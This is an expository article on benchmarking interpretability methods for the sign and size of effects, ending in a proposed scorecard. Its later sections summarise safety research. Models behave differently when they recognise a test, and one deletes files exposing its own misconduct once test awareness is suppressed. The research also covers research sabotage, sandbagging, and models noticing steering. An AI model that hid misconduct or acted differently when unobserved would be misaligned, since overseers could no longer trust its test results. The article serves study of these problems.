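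The selected features' advantage over random ones in shifting the margin may come partly from differences in the interventions' size and context. Adjusting for these differences reduced the advantage from 0.041 to 0.021, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, although the advantage remained for the answer options alone. At the last token of the prompt, where the probes had predicted errors better than on the question or the options, the selected features shifted the margin less than random ones (0.154 compared with 0.237).

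The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method for detecting false answers. Its features predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78, but random sets of 100 features reached 0.76, so a good score is weak evidence of which features matter. HalluSAE's features shifted the margin by 1.76 on average, over ten times as much as the selected features at the same position, but the shifts did not reliably favour the right answer. HalluSAE's features corrected 0.33 percent of wrong answers, about the same as random features. The median HalluSAE feature was active on 58 percent of prompts, and nearly all of the method's features failed the filter for format and topic.

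### How a predictor can lack a fixed sign

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found no stable direction of effect when they changed the prompt format or the order of the answers, although neither change alters a question's meaning. They found no evidence that the selected features kept the same sign more reliably than random features did.

The comparison across formats and answer orders is better evidence of instability than the average signed shifts, which are +0.002 on the question and −0.005 on the answer options. These averages combine suppression with amplification, which should have opposite effects and so tend to cancel, even for a feature with a perfectly consistent sign.

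A feature can have the same effect on the model's output for every question, yet make the correct answer more likely on some questions and less likely on others. Suppose amplifying a feature always raises the logit of the letter A by 1, and a question has two options, Paris (correct) and Rome. If Paris is option A, amplifying the feature raises the correct answer's margin over the wrong one by 1. If the options swap places, it lowers the margin by 1. The researchers' filter might not catch this, because it tests whether a feature's activation varies with the correct answer's letter, not whether the feature makes the model favor a particular letter.

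A feature that tracks uncertainty could predict errors, yet amplifying it could shift the model towards the right answer when it was wrong and away from it when it was right. Suppose the feature is active on hard questions, which the model often gets wrong, and amplifying it halves the margin in favour of the right answer. A margin of −2, where the model is wrong, would rise to −1, while a margin of +2, where it is right, would fall to +1.

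In both examples, the effect has a clear sign on some other output measure, such as the logit of A or the model's confidence. The question of whether the feature "promotes errors" has no single answer, and a benchmark that required one would be measuring the mix of questions in its test set. Nourbakhsh and colleagues similarly conclude that their features reflect context-dependent competition between answers. They studied only two small models and four layers, so features in larger models might have more consistent effects.

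### Descriptions that reverse the order

Most SAE features come with a short description written by a language model, which has read texts that activate the feature. Another language model then scores the description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two inexpensive tests:

- In detection, the scorer reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature.
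- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marks are on the words that activate the feature.

Both tests treat a description as a yes-or-no classifier. Paulo and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because a typical feature is inactive on almost all text, so whether it is active accounts for most of the variation in its activation. Fuzzing scores also had a higher rank correlation with human ratings (0.69) than scores from an older test (0.60). In the older test, which takes much more compute, the scorer predicts the strength of the activation at every word.

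A yes-or-no test cannot check whether a description is right about which inputs activate a feature more strongly. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on "furious", 4 on "annoyed" and 0 on "calm". The descriptions "responds to anger, especially fury" and "responds to anger, especially mild annoyance" both correctly identify the two words that activate the feature, but the second is wrong about which one activates it more strongly.

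In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built 80 synthetic features of this kind, each with a correct description and a reversed one of similar length. They checked whether each scoring method gave the correct description a higher score. In their own method, DAME, the scorer ranks three passages, one with high activation, one with medium and one with low. In another method, discretised magnitude, the scorer rates the strength of the activation on a fixed scale. The table counts a tie as half a success, so random guessing would average 40.

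| Scoring method | Successes out of 80 |
|---|---|
| DAME | 80 |
| Discretised magnitude | 70.5 |
| Detection | 46.5 |
| A second yes-or-no method | 24.5 |
| Fuzzing | 19.5 |

Discretised magnitude preferred the correct description for 67 features, so it must have tied on 7 and preferred the reversed one for 6. Detection mostly produced ties, as expected from a test that ignores strength. Fuzzing scored 19.5, which is worse than guessing and means it preferred the reversed description for at least 41 of the 80 features.

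One plausible reason is that the scorer treats "weakly active" as "not active". The correct description plays down the medium examples, so the scorer may reject them. The reversed description draws attention to them, and the scorer may still recognise the strongest examples without help. Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of fuzzing, so the exact result may not hold for the original.

The test also used artificial features and was designed around the distinction that DAME measures. On real features from more than 600 SAEs, scorers using DAME put the three passages in exactly the right order a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. DAME measures only the order of activations, so a description could pass while badly misjudging their sizes or getting the direction of the feature's effect on the output backwards.

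*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports another weakness of fuzzing, found in runs stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features. Passages that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked words on average, compared with 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that only counted marks, given how many the inactive passages had, was right 97 percent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. Language models that read the descriptions were right 84 percent of the time. When Chen removed this clue, the accuracy of the one original scorer available for retesting barely changed, so that scorer had probably not relied on it. Still, a high fuzzing score alone does not show that the description was informative.

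### Scoring a description by the feature's effect

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the output than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text that activates this feature has no simple pattern, and the feature's description scored only 0.6 on detection.

They therefore proposed intervention scoring. The model writes text with and without a change to the feature, and a scorer calculates the description's probability given each text. The score is the average increase in log probability when the feature is changed. If the log probability of "words about reputation" is −30 given the text written without the change and −26 given the text written with it, the score is 4, so the description is about 55 times as probable. Very strong interventions can make any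 feature look easy to describe by forcing the same output every time, so the researchers compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

Fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation across features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Features with poor descriptions of their inputs therefore tended to have somewhat clearer effects on the output. A benchmark that used only fuzzing would score these features too low.

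Intervention scoring tests effects directly, but it probably shares AxBench's weakness with suppression, because a scorer can't detect the loss of words that rarely appear in ordinary text.

### Shrunken activations

SAEs can also misreport the size of an activation. Early designs used an L1 penalty to keep most features inactive, and the penalty shrinks the active ones too. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a single feature. If its correct activation is 1 and the SAE reports f, training minimises

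(1 − f)² + λf

The minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2, so when λ = 1 the SAE activation is 0.5 instead of the 1 it would be at λ = 0. As in the lasso with uncorrelated variables, strong and weak activations shrink by the same amount, so the weakest become zero. AUROC would hardly reveal the problem because it ignores the size of activations.

Wright and Sharkey had pointed out shrinkage earlier in 2024 and proposed correcting it after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead built a gated SAE, in which one calculation determines which features are active and another estimates how active they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the first. To measure the remaining bias, they found the divisor that made the SAE's reconstructions most accurate. A divisor below 1 indicates shrinkage. Ordinary SAEs had divisors below 1, which fell as the penalty rose, while gated SAEs had divisors of about 1.

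Rescaling the activations of an ordinary SAE removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the penalty had also led the ordinary SAE to learn worse directions. This resembles the lasso example, in which re-estimating the coefficients could not repair a poor choice of variables.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the L1 penalty. Their TopK design keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. To test for shrinkage, they kept the same features active and adjusted only the sizes of their activations to improve the reconstruction. This tended to raise the activations in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs.

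Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a small artificial network. The adjustment raised activations in the L1 SAE by 22.5 percent on average, so the original values were about 18 percent too low. In the TopK SAE, the average fell by only 0.05 percent. The adjustment still removed 65 percent of the TopK SAE's reconstruction error, so individual activations were often wrong but not consistently too low.

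Many current SAEs avoid this kind of shrinkage. The public SAEs for the Qwen3 models that Zhang and Wang tested use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features across a batch of inputs. Another common design, JumpReLU, sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest at full size. A benchmark that reports size errors should state which kind of SAE it used, because a result from an older L1 design may not apply to a newer one.

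### One direction for two opposite features

Bal's artificial network also shows how a common detection score can miss a reversed sign. Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if the absolute value of its cosine similarity with some SAE direction is close to 1, so an SAE direction that points in exactly the opposite direction gets a perfect score.

The network compressed 32 input features into 8 numbers and stored some pairs of features as opposite directions. For one such pair, the SAE learned a single direction. This direction matched both features almost perfectly by absolute cosine similarity, which ignores sign, and scored 0.9997 for the second feature despite pointing the opposite way. SAE activations cannot be negative, so the SAE feature was active whenever the first input feature was present alone and never when the second was present alone. Removing the SAE feature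 therefore had no effect on the second input feature. In an SAE that appeared to recover all 22 of the features the network represented well, 2 of the 22 had this problem.

Researchers could still control the second feature by subtracting the learned direction. Across five such pairs, steering with the correct sign changed the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the average other output. Bal's first version of the steering test always added the direction. When checked on a feature with a reversed match, that version measured an effect of exactly zero, because the network's outputs cannot fall below zero.

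## Safety conclusions that depend on direction

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered SAE features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The model claimed to be conscious more often when they suppressed the features and less often when they amplified them. The researchers suggest that models may be roleplaying when they deny having experiences. This interpretation depends on the sign of the effect, because the opposite result would have suggested that models roleplay when they claim to have them.

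### The deception-feature experiment

Berg and colleagues first tested seven commercial models. They told each model to focus on its own focusing and keep feeding the result back in, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. After control prompts, such as an instruction to write a history of the Roman empire, six of the seven almost never did. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience in every trial even when the researchers asked the question without any preparation.

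To find out whether such reports were roleplay, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, for which the company Goodfire had trained SAEs. They chose features with labels such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-focusing prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly.

The researchers steered six features one at a time, at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs per strength. For all six, suppression raised the rate of "yes" answers to nearly 100 percent, and amplification sharply reduced it. They then steered two to four randomly chosen deception features together, with 50 trials each for suppression and amplification. The model claimed consciousness in 96 percent of trials with suppression and 16 percent with amplification, so the direction of the effect on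 its answers is clear.

### Two signs to check

The roleplay argument also depends on whether amplifying the features increases or reduces deception. Like the inverted steering vectors, these features could detect deception and still suppress it when amplified. The 16 percent figure would then come from the more honest condition, and the conclusion would reverse.

| | Suppression raises claims of consciousness | Suppression lowers claims of consciousness |
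|---|---|---|
| Suppression makes the model more honest | The denials look like an act | The claims look like an act |
| Suppression makes the model less honest | The claims look like an act | The denials look like an act |

Berg and colleagues checked the second sign on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The model's average truthfulness was 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification, and it was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare. This supports the top left cell of the table.

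The check is incomplete, however, because the paper gives no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model. If that score were 0.30, suppression would have made the model more truthful, but if it were 0.60, both changes would have made it less truthful, amplification more so. The researchers write that suppression increased factual accuracy, but they show only that accuracy was higher under suppression than under amplification. The language model that graded the answers also had to label each one truthful or deceptive, so an honest mistake counted as deception.

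### Explanations that survive a correct sign

Even if both signs are right, the features may control something other than honesty, such as a tendency to say no. The researchers asked about consciousness in only one form, so "yes" always meant a claim and "no" always meant a denial. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the ten deception-related features that occurred most often in its experiments, and two of them are labeled "Negation" and "Negation and inability". A search for deception features can evidently turn up features for negation. A simple test would be to also ask the reverse question, whether the model lacks subjective experience. If suppression merely made the model agree more, the model would answer "yes" to both questions.

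Another candidate is the stock language AI assistants use about themselves. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a feature that is often active on phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to". Suppressing such a feature could remove the usual disclaimer without making the model more honest.

Berg and colleagues reply to both suggestions by pointing to their control prompts. Steering in either direction after those prompts produced no claims of consciousness, whereas a general tendency to agree should have produced some. But the model may have been so close to certain denial after those prompts that steering could not produce a visible change. In the main experiment, the odds of a claim were 24 to 1 with suppression and 0.19 to 1 with amplification, a ratio of about 126. If the amplified model would claim consciousness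 once in 10,000 answers after a control prompt, the same ratio would raise the rate to only 1.2 percent with suppression, and the 20 trials they ran would probably include no claims.

Developers also train many models to deny being conscious, so suppression might just weaken the effect of that training. To test this, the researchers steered the same features on violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm prompts, and another model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. If the features caused refusals in general, suppressing them should have made the answers more harmful. The average ratings under suppression stayed between 1.00 and 1.35. The largest difference was in the opposite direction, with answers to toxic prompts averaging 1.00 under suppression and 2.05 under amplification. This is reasonable evidence against a general refusal feature, but it can't rule out one that controls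 only the trained denial of consciousness.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, tested the refusal explanation more directly in three small models. They removed the direction in the models' activations that produces refusals, then asked the models to rate how far various things have minds. The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 out of 10, but their ratings also rose for technological objects, from 1.88 to 3.66, and for natural things other than animals, from 2.26 to 4.33. The models never rated their own minds significantly differently from those of chatbots in general. These results fit a general increase in the models' willingness to attribute minds better than they fit the models revealing something they know about themselves.

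Kim and colleagues also added a "consciousness vector", which raised the self-rating to 7.04. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that they built the vector by subtracting activations on denials of consciousness from activations on affirmations. Steering with it shows that the model's report depends on the representation that precedes it, but doesn't show that the report depends on any experience.

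Refusal training can also suppress true reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They found features that produce "No" by default. Removing the refusal direction raised correct detections from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent, so many of the model's original denials were false. The researchers could tell because they knew when they had injected a thought. Researchers have no such check on consciousness, so even if refusal training explains the denials of consciousness, those denials could be true or false.

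Šekrst traced where denials of consciousness come from by counting phrases in training data. "As an AI language model" never appears in the Pile, a large text collection used for the first stage of training. It appears about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the example dialogues later used to train the assistant OLMo 2. The finished assistant, with about a billion parameters, said it was conscious in 2 of 25 answers to a plain question, and in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Changing the wording shifted this model's answers almost as much as feature steering shifted Llama's.

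Šekrst concludes that trained denials and trained affirmations are equally poor evidence about what a model experiences. Berg and colleagues mention among their limitations that the model may be imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay, and Šekrst favours this explanation. If it is correct, the sign of a roleplay feature's effect would not reveal the imitation.

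None of these studies repeats the original feature steering experiment. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) covers a similar subject, but it studied small models. It reached the conclusion in its title. The steering result may also not carry over to other models, because their training differs. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, questioned 115 models about their preferences and the texture of their thinking. Most models rarely denied having either, but those in the Qwen 3.5 family did so in 82 to 95 percent of conversations.

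A useful replication would include random features, which Berg and colleagues don't report testing. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small experiment with the same model and Goodfire's features. Researchers told the model to hide its abilities, then tried to recover them by steering. Features related to hiding or deception worked only slightly better than unrelated ones. Random disruption would not easily explain why all six of Berg and colleagues' deception features pushed the answers in the same direction, but without a control, nobody knows how much of the 80-point difference is specific to deception.

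### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Safety tests put a model in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. The count is misleading if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour, so developers have started to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and measure how the count changes. Whether the count rises or falls determines how to correct the test result.

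| Misbehaviour when researchers suppress test awareness | What it implies about the original result |
|---|---|
| Rises | The test made the model look safer than it is |
| Stays the same | Awareness did not affect the result, or the steering failed to suppress it |
| Falls | The test made the model look less safe than it is, perhaps because it was playing along with a fictional scenario |

The most detailed public example is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety testing report published with the model in 2025. Anthropic selected 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, where one prompt described the model as being tested and the other described it as having a conversation. Researchers then steered against each direction while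 the model took the safety tests.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (tempting chances to misbehave unseen), 100 prompts | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0 | up to a few percent | over 40% |
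| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not stated |

In one honeypot, the model could delete files that would expose its own misconduct. It refused when unsteered but deleted them when researchers suppressed the "testing" direction. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength on the honeypots. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so disruption from steering probably doesn't explain the increase in misaligned actions on its own.

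Anthropic also checked whether the steering had the intended effect. If one of the steering vectors had been inverted, steering against it would have strengthened the model's awareness, and a rise in misbehaviour would have meant the opposite. On the honeypots, all 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often, which is good evidence that they had the intended sign.

The honeypot and sabotage results suggest that the original tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But the unsteered model took no misaligned actions, so steering could not have lowered its rate of misalignment. An earlier snapshot of the model gave a fairer test of direction because it sometimes misbehaved without steering. Suppressing awareness raised that snapshot's rate significantly, in some cases above Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots.

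The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The top figure of 8 to 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, each from 100 prompts, so it probably overstates the effect on new prompts. Reporting the worst result is still sensible for a safety case. Anthropic notes that this figure stayed below Claude Sonnet 4's 11 percent, but a gap of 2 or 3 points on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance. The comparison is much more convincing on research sabotage, where the gap is nearly 40 points.

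In longer simulated conversations, suppressing several of the directions also increased behaviour that an automated auditor flagged as concerning, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic acknowledges that some directions might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, or that steering might have weakened the model's reasoning. Either could increase misbehaviour even if test awareness had no effect.

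### Results from other models

Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided some of this uncertainty by training a model to react to tests in a known way. The model added type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program uses) mainly when it believed someone was evaluating it. Steering then made it write code during evaluation as it would in ordinary use. A steering vector with the wrong sign would have been obvious, because it would have made type hints more common. The researchers built the vector from the original model, before the extra training, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't know what a model has learned to do in tests.

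With ordinary open models, this kind of check can be difficult. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on six models. At the best layer, it separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of test awareness. In three of the four models they steered, steering towards "evaluation" raised the average rating of awareness in the answers by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not reliably lower the rating, which was already almost zero. A developer who suppressed awareness in these models could not confirm it with Anthropic's method of counting mentions of tests.

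In several layers, particularly of the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order. A chart in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) does not show this reversal because it plots the distance of AUROC from 0.5 without its sign. Layers with AUROCs of 0.8 and 0.2 would look equally good. That is fine for finding where a model holds the information, but someone who used the chart to choose a layer for steering could choose one where the direction is reversed.

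*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness can change how often models comply with harmful requests, and that the effect varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and found effects on three separate tasks that random vectors did not reproduce. It also reports that rewritten prompts pushed a model's accuracy at saying whether it was in a test below chance, although a probe on the same model still distinguished tests from non-tests with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

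Anthropic repeated its experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial online summary of the model's system card, reports that suppressing awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. It also describes a chart of six steering conditions as showing a positive correlation between awareness and misbehaviour. This correlation seems to suggest the opposite effect, since suppression lowers awareness and reportedly increased misuse. Both statements could be true if the pattern among the steered conditions differs from the gap between them and the unsteered model, but a reader who saw only the chart's description would probably draw the wrong conclusion about the tests.

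Steering could itself alert a model that researchers are experimenting on it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that specially trained models detected up to 95.5 percent of steering vectors for concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unsteered controls. Developers therefore can't assume that models won't notice steering, although this result doesn't show that ordinary models notice when researchers suppress their test awareness.

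### What different safety uses need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats monitoring and steering as separate applications. The two applications require different information about a component.

Flagging inputs or answers for human review needs only detection. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an SAE feature that separates things a model knows about from things it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.81. Steering this feature alone did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse, but it could still help reviewers find answers that the model might have made up. The only direction reviewers need to know is whether a high score means "known" or "unknown", which a few labelled examples would settle.

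To suppress a harmful tendency, an engineer must know the sign of the effect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that steering against deception in Llama-3.1-70B changed fabricated answers into honest ones far more often than random steering did, although the test used few scenarios. Glover, in *Caught and Corrected*, describes a direction that detects deception with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 across four models and also makes models more truthful. Detection suggested the right sign in that case, but guessing the sign from a vector's name is risky. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, vectors for positive emotions made that model take more destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions made it take fewer. Suppressing negative emotions to make the model safer might therefore make it more destructive.

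To tell whether a component causes bad behaviour or guards against it, researchers also need to know the sign of its effect, sometimes at several strengths. Failure First's *Mythos System Card Analysis* describes features for transgressive actions in Mythos Preview that promote such actions at low activation and suppress them at high activation. Weak activation may accompany the idea of breaking a rule, while strong activation may cause the model to detect the violation and stop. A researcher who tested only one strength could mistake a safeguard for a cause, or the reverse.

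Developers need to know the size of an effect to judge whether a mitigation is sufficient. If they know only that test awareness reduces misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they have reason to distrust a misbehaviour score of zero, but they can't tell whether the real rate is 1 percent or 30 percent.

| Safety use | What it needs | Documented example | Would a cheap behavioural test catch a sign error? |
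|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging inputs or answers for review | Detection | The feature for known and unknown things, AUROC 0.81 | The sign of the effect doesn't matter; labelled examples show whether the score reads backwards |
| Suppressing a harmful tendency | Sign | Steering against fabrication in Llama-3.1-70B | Yes, if the behaviour is common and safe to provoke |
| Deciding whether a component is a cause or a safeguard | Sign, at several strengths | Transgressive-action features in Claude Mythos Preview | Only if the test includes situations where the safeguard acts |
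| Judging that a mitigation is sufficient | Size | Claude Sonnet 4.5's honeypot score, 0 unsteered and up to 8 to 9% with awareness suppressed | Often, but the test may still misjudge the size |

The number of prompts a behavioural test needs depends mostly on how common the behaviour is. If a steering vector with the wrong sign doubles the rate of a harmful behaviour from 20 to 40 percent, about 40 prompts with steering and 40 without are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. If it doubles the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the test needs about 120,000 prompts in each condition. Developers worry most about behaviours that are rare or that they can't safely provoke, such as sabotage by a model that believes nobody is watching. For those behaviours, a developer may have to rely on the sign given by an interpretability method.

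## How a benchmark could score direction and size

Developers can rely on the signs a method assigns to effects only if someone has measured how often those signs are wrong. This requires comparing them with the true effects, which researchers have obtained in several ways.

| Case | Source of the true effects | Main cause of wrong signs or sizes | Do the usual scores show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
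| Input explanations | Known coefficients, hand-built networks, or changing the input and rerunning the model | Systematic: a score for a large change can't predict the effect of a small one | AUROC no; squared error mixes sign with size |
| Circuits | Patching everything outside the circuit, or a list of edges in a specially trained model | Random and systematic: edge scores vary between prompts, and other parts compensate | CPR partly; CMD and AUROC no |
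| Attribution patching | Exact patching of single components | Systematic: the output curves | No, because rankings use absolute scores |
| Steering vectors | Steering at many strengths | Systematic: some heads detect a concept and suppress it | AUROC no; steering scores show a failure but not its cause |
| SAE features | Changing single features, or artificial networks | No fixed sign across prompts; shrinkage in older designs | AUROC no |

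The true effects are most certain in a hand-built network, but the results can depend on how its designers built it. Matuszek and colleagues gave each of their 14 chemical detectors two alternative final steps, and both versions classified the test molecules perfectly. Integrated gradients ranked the relevant atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 detectors with one final step, but for only 1 with the other. Intervening on a real model avoids this problem but takes more runs.

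### Who already scores direction

OpenXAI, XAI-Units, MIB and AxBench don't report how often a method gives a detected effect the wrong sign. OpenXAI (Agarwal et al.) comes closest, but its sign agreement score also falls when a method picks the wrong features. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that grade answers during training, compares the absolute values of attribution scores and patching effects, which discards the signs of both.

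The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues proposes a general framework for evaluating interpretability methods. One of its measures, effect agreement, is the correlation between a method's scores and the measured effects. Another, effect-size error, is the average absolute difference between them. Neither measure isolates direction. A third, behavioural coverage, is the share of inputs on which a component's absolute effect exceeds some minimum. A component that strongly promotes a behaviour on half the inputs and strongly suppresses it on the rest would have full coverage.

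Some recent work scores direction in narrower settings. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) tests whether an explanation of a tabular classifier predicts which way an edit will move the output, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. The test uses only 12 queries per dataset. If each query counts once, guessing would get 9 or more right about 7 percent of the time.

### Direction scores in gene experiments

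Biologists face a similar problem when they switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Researchers train models to predict these responses, and several of their benchmarks score direction separately. These benchmarks differ mainly in which genes they count.

| Source | Genes that count | If the model predicts no change |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Guided Retrieval* | The 2,000 most variable genes | Wrong, unless the true change is also zero |
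| Cell-Eval | Genes with a detected change in both the prediction and the experiment | The gene doesn't count |
| *AmbiModBench* | The genes with the largest measured changes, such as the top 100 | Half credit |

*LLM-Guided Retrieval for Prediction of Molecular Perturbation Responses* (2026) includes genes that barely respond, so noise can determine many of the signs it scores. Cell-Eval, a set of measures described in *PerturbDiff* (2026), separates direction from detection cleanly, but a model can score well by detecting only a few easy genes. *AmbiModBench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) chooses genes by their measured response alone, so every model is scored on the same genes.

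Huang and colleagues also show why a direction score needs a baseline. Many genes respond the same way whichever gene the experimenter changes, so a model can get most signs right by always predicting the average response. On one dataset, their best simple model beat this baseline by only 2.3 percentage points over the top 100 genes. On another, it had no detectable advantage. An interpretability benchmark could use either the most common sign or each component's average effect on other tasks as its baseline.

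Measures of size and pattern can disagree about the same prediction. Huang and colleagues took the response measured in one batch of cells as a prediction for another batch, then blended it with the average response to all the genes. If a is the weight on the specific measurement, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)² × (squared size of the specific response) + a² × (noise in the prediction) + (noise in the test batch)

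Squared error was lowest at a = 0.2, but correlation and the share of the 20 strongest genes recovered both kept rising up to a = 1. A benchmark that used squared error would therefore give the best score to a prediction that had lost most of what was specific to the gene.

*Chem-PerturBridge* (2026) compared the effects of the same drugs across datasets and found that the sizes of the changes correlated weakly, but their directions generally agreed well. Two datasets could therefore appear to have little in common on a benchmark that required accurate sizes, while a direction score would reveal a useful shared signal. Direction can be easier to reproduce than size in biology, but interpretability researchers can't assume the same, because steering vectors can have the opposite of their intended effect.

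### A scorecard

An interpretability benchmark could report five numbers for each method. The designer first measures every component's effect by direct intervention and chooses a minimum size m, below which an effect is too small to matter. The method outputs a score for each component, a list of the components it reports as having an effect, and the sign of each listed component's effect or "unknown".

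| Number | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC of the absolute scores, with true effects of at least m as the positive cases |
| Sign accuracy | The share of true effects of at least m that the method gives the right sign |
| Sign-error rate | Among effects the method reports with a sign, the share whose true effect is at least m and has the opposite sign |
| Size ratio | The median of estimated size divided by true size, over true effects of at least m |
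| Unknown | The share of true effects of at least m whose sign the method leaves open |

Sign accuracy and the sign-error rate measure different things. Suppose there are 20 true effects, and a method reports signs for only five of them, all correct. Its sign accuracy is 25 percent, which is too low for a researcher who wants a complete account of the behaviour. But an engineer who acts only on the reported signs needs to know the sign-error rate, which is zero.

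The scorecard separates the methods in the ten-component example. Suppose each method reports the four components with its largest absolute scores.

| Method | AUROC | Sign accuracy | Sign-error rate | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 0.99 |
| B | 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.99 |
| A, multiplied by five | 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 4.96 |

The size ratio ignores sign, so errors in direction and errors in size appear in separate columns. But a median can hide a few large errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested attribution patching on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error, so a benchmark should also list the ratios for the largest true effects. That list would include head L4H11, whose effect attribution patching underestimated with a ratio of 0.23.

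Some methods produce scores that aren't in the units of the output, such as probe weights. The designer can find one multiplier that fits these scores to the true effects of some components, then calculate the size ratio on the others. The multiplier has to be positive, because a negative one would flip every sign and hide the errors of a method that got most of them wrong.

### Estimating sign errors without knowing the truth

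Outside a benchmark, users don't know the true effects. Statisticians have ways to limit or estimate the share of wrong signs from the data alone, and a benchmark can test whether these estimates hold for interpretability methods.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported effects that aren't real. The directional version also counts real effects reported with the wrong sign. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005) proved that a small addition to a standard procedure keeps this rate below a chosen limit when the estimates are independent. To use it on attention heads, a researcher would:

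1. Estimate each head's effect on many prompts and calculate a p-value from how much the estimates vary.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its position in the list, times the limit, divided by the number of heads.
4. Report every head up to that point, with the sign of its estimate.

Suppose eight heads have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.045, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and the limit is 10 percent. The fourth p-value, 0.045, is below its cut-off of 4 × 0.10/8 = 0.05, but all the later ones are above theirs. The researcher therefore reports signs for the first four heads and marks the rest as unknown.

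This limit applies to the whole list, but Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, introduced a measure for each effect. The local false sign rate is the probability of getting an effect's sign wrong if forced to call it positive or negative. In his example, an effect has a 95 percent chance of being negative, a 3 percent chance of being zero and a 2 percent chance of being positive. The best guess is "negative", and the local false sign rate is 5 percent. The chance of no effect is 3 percent, so a claim about the effect's direction is more likely to be wrong than a claim that the effect exists.

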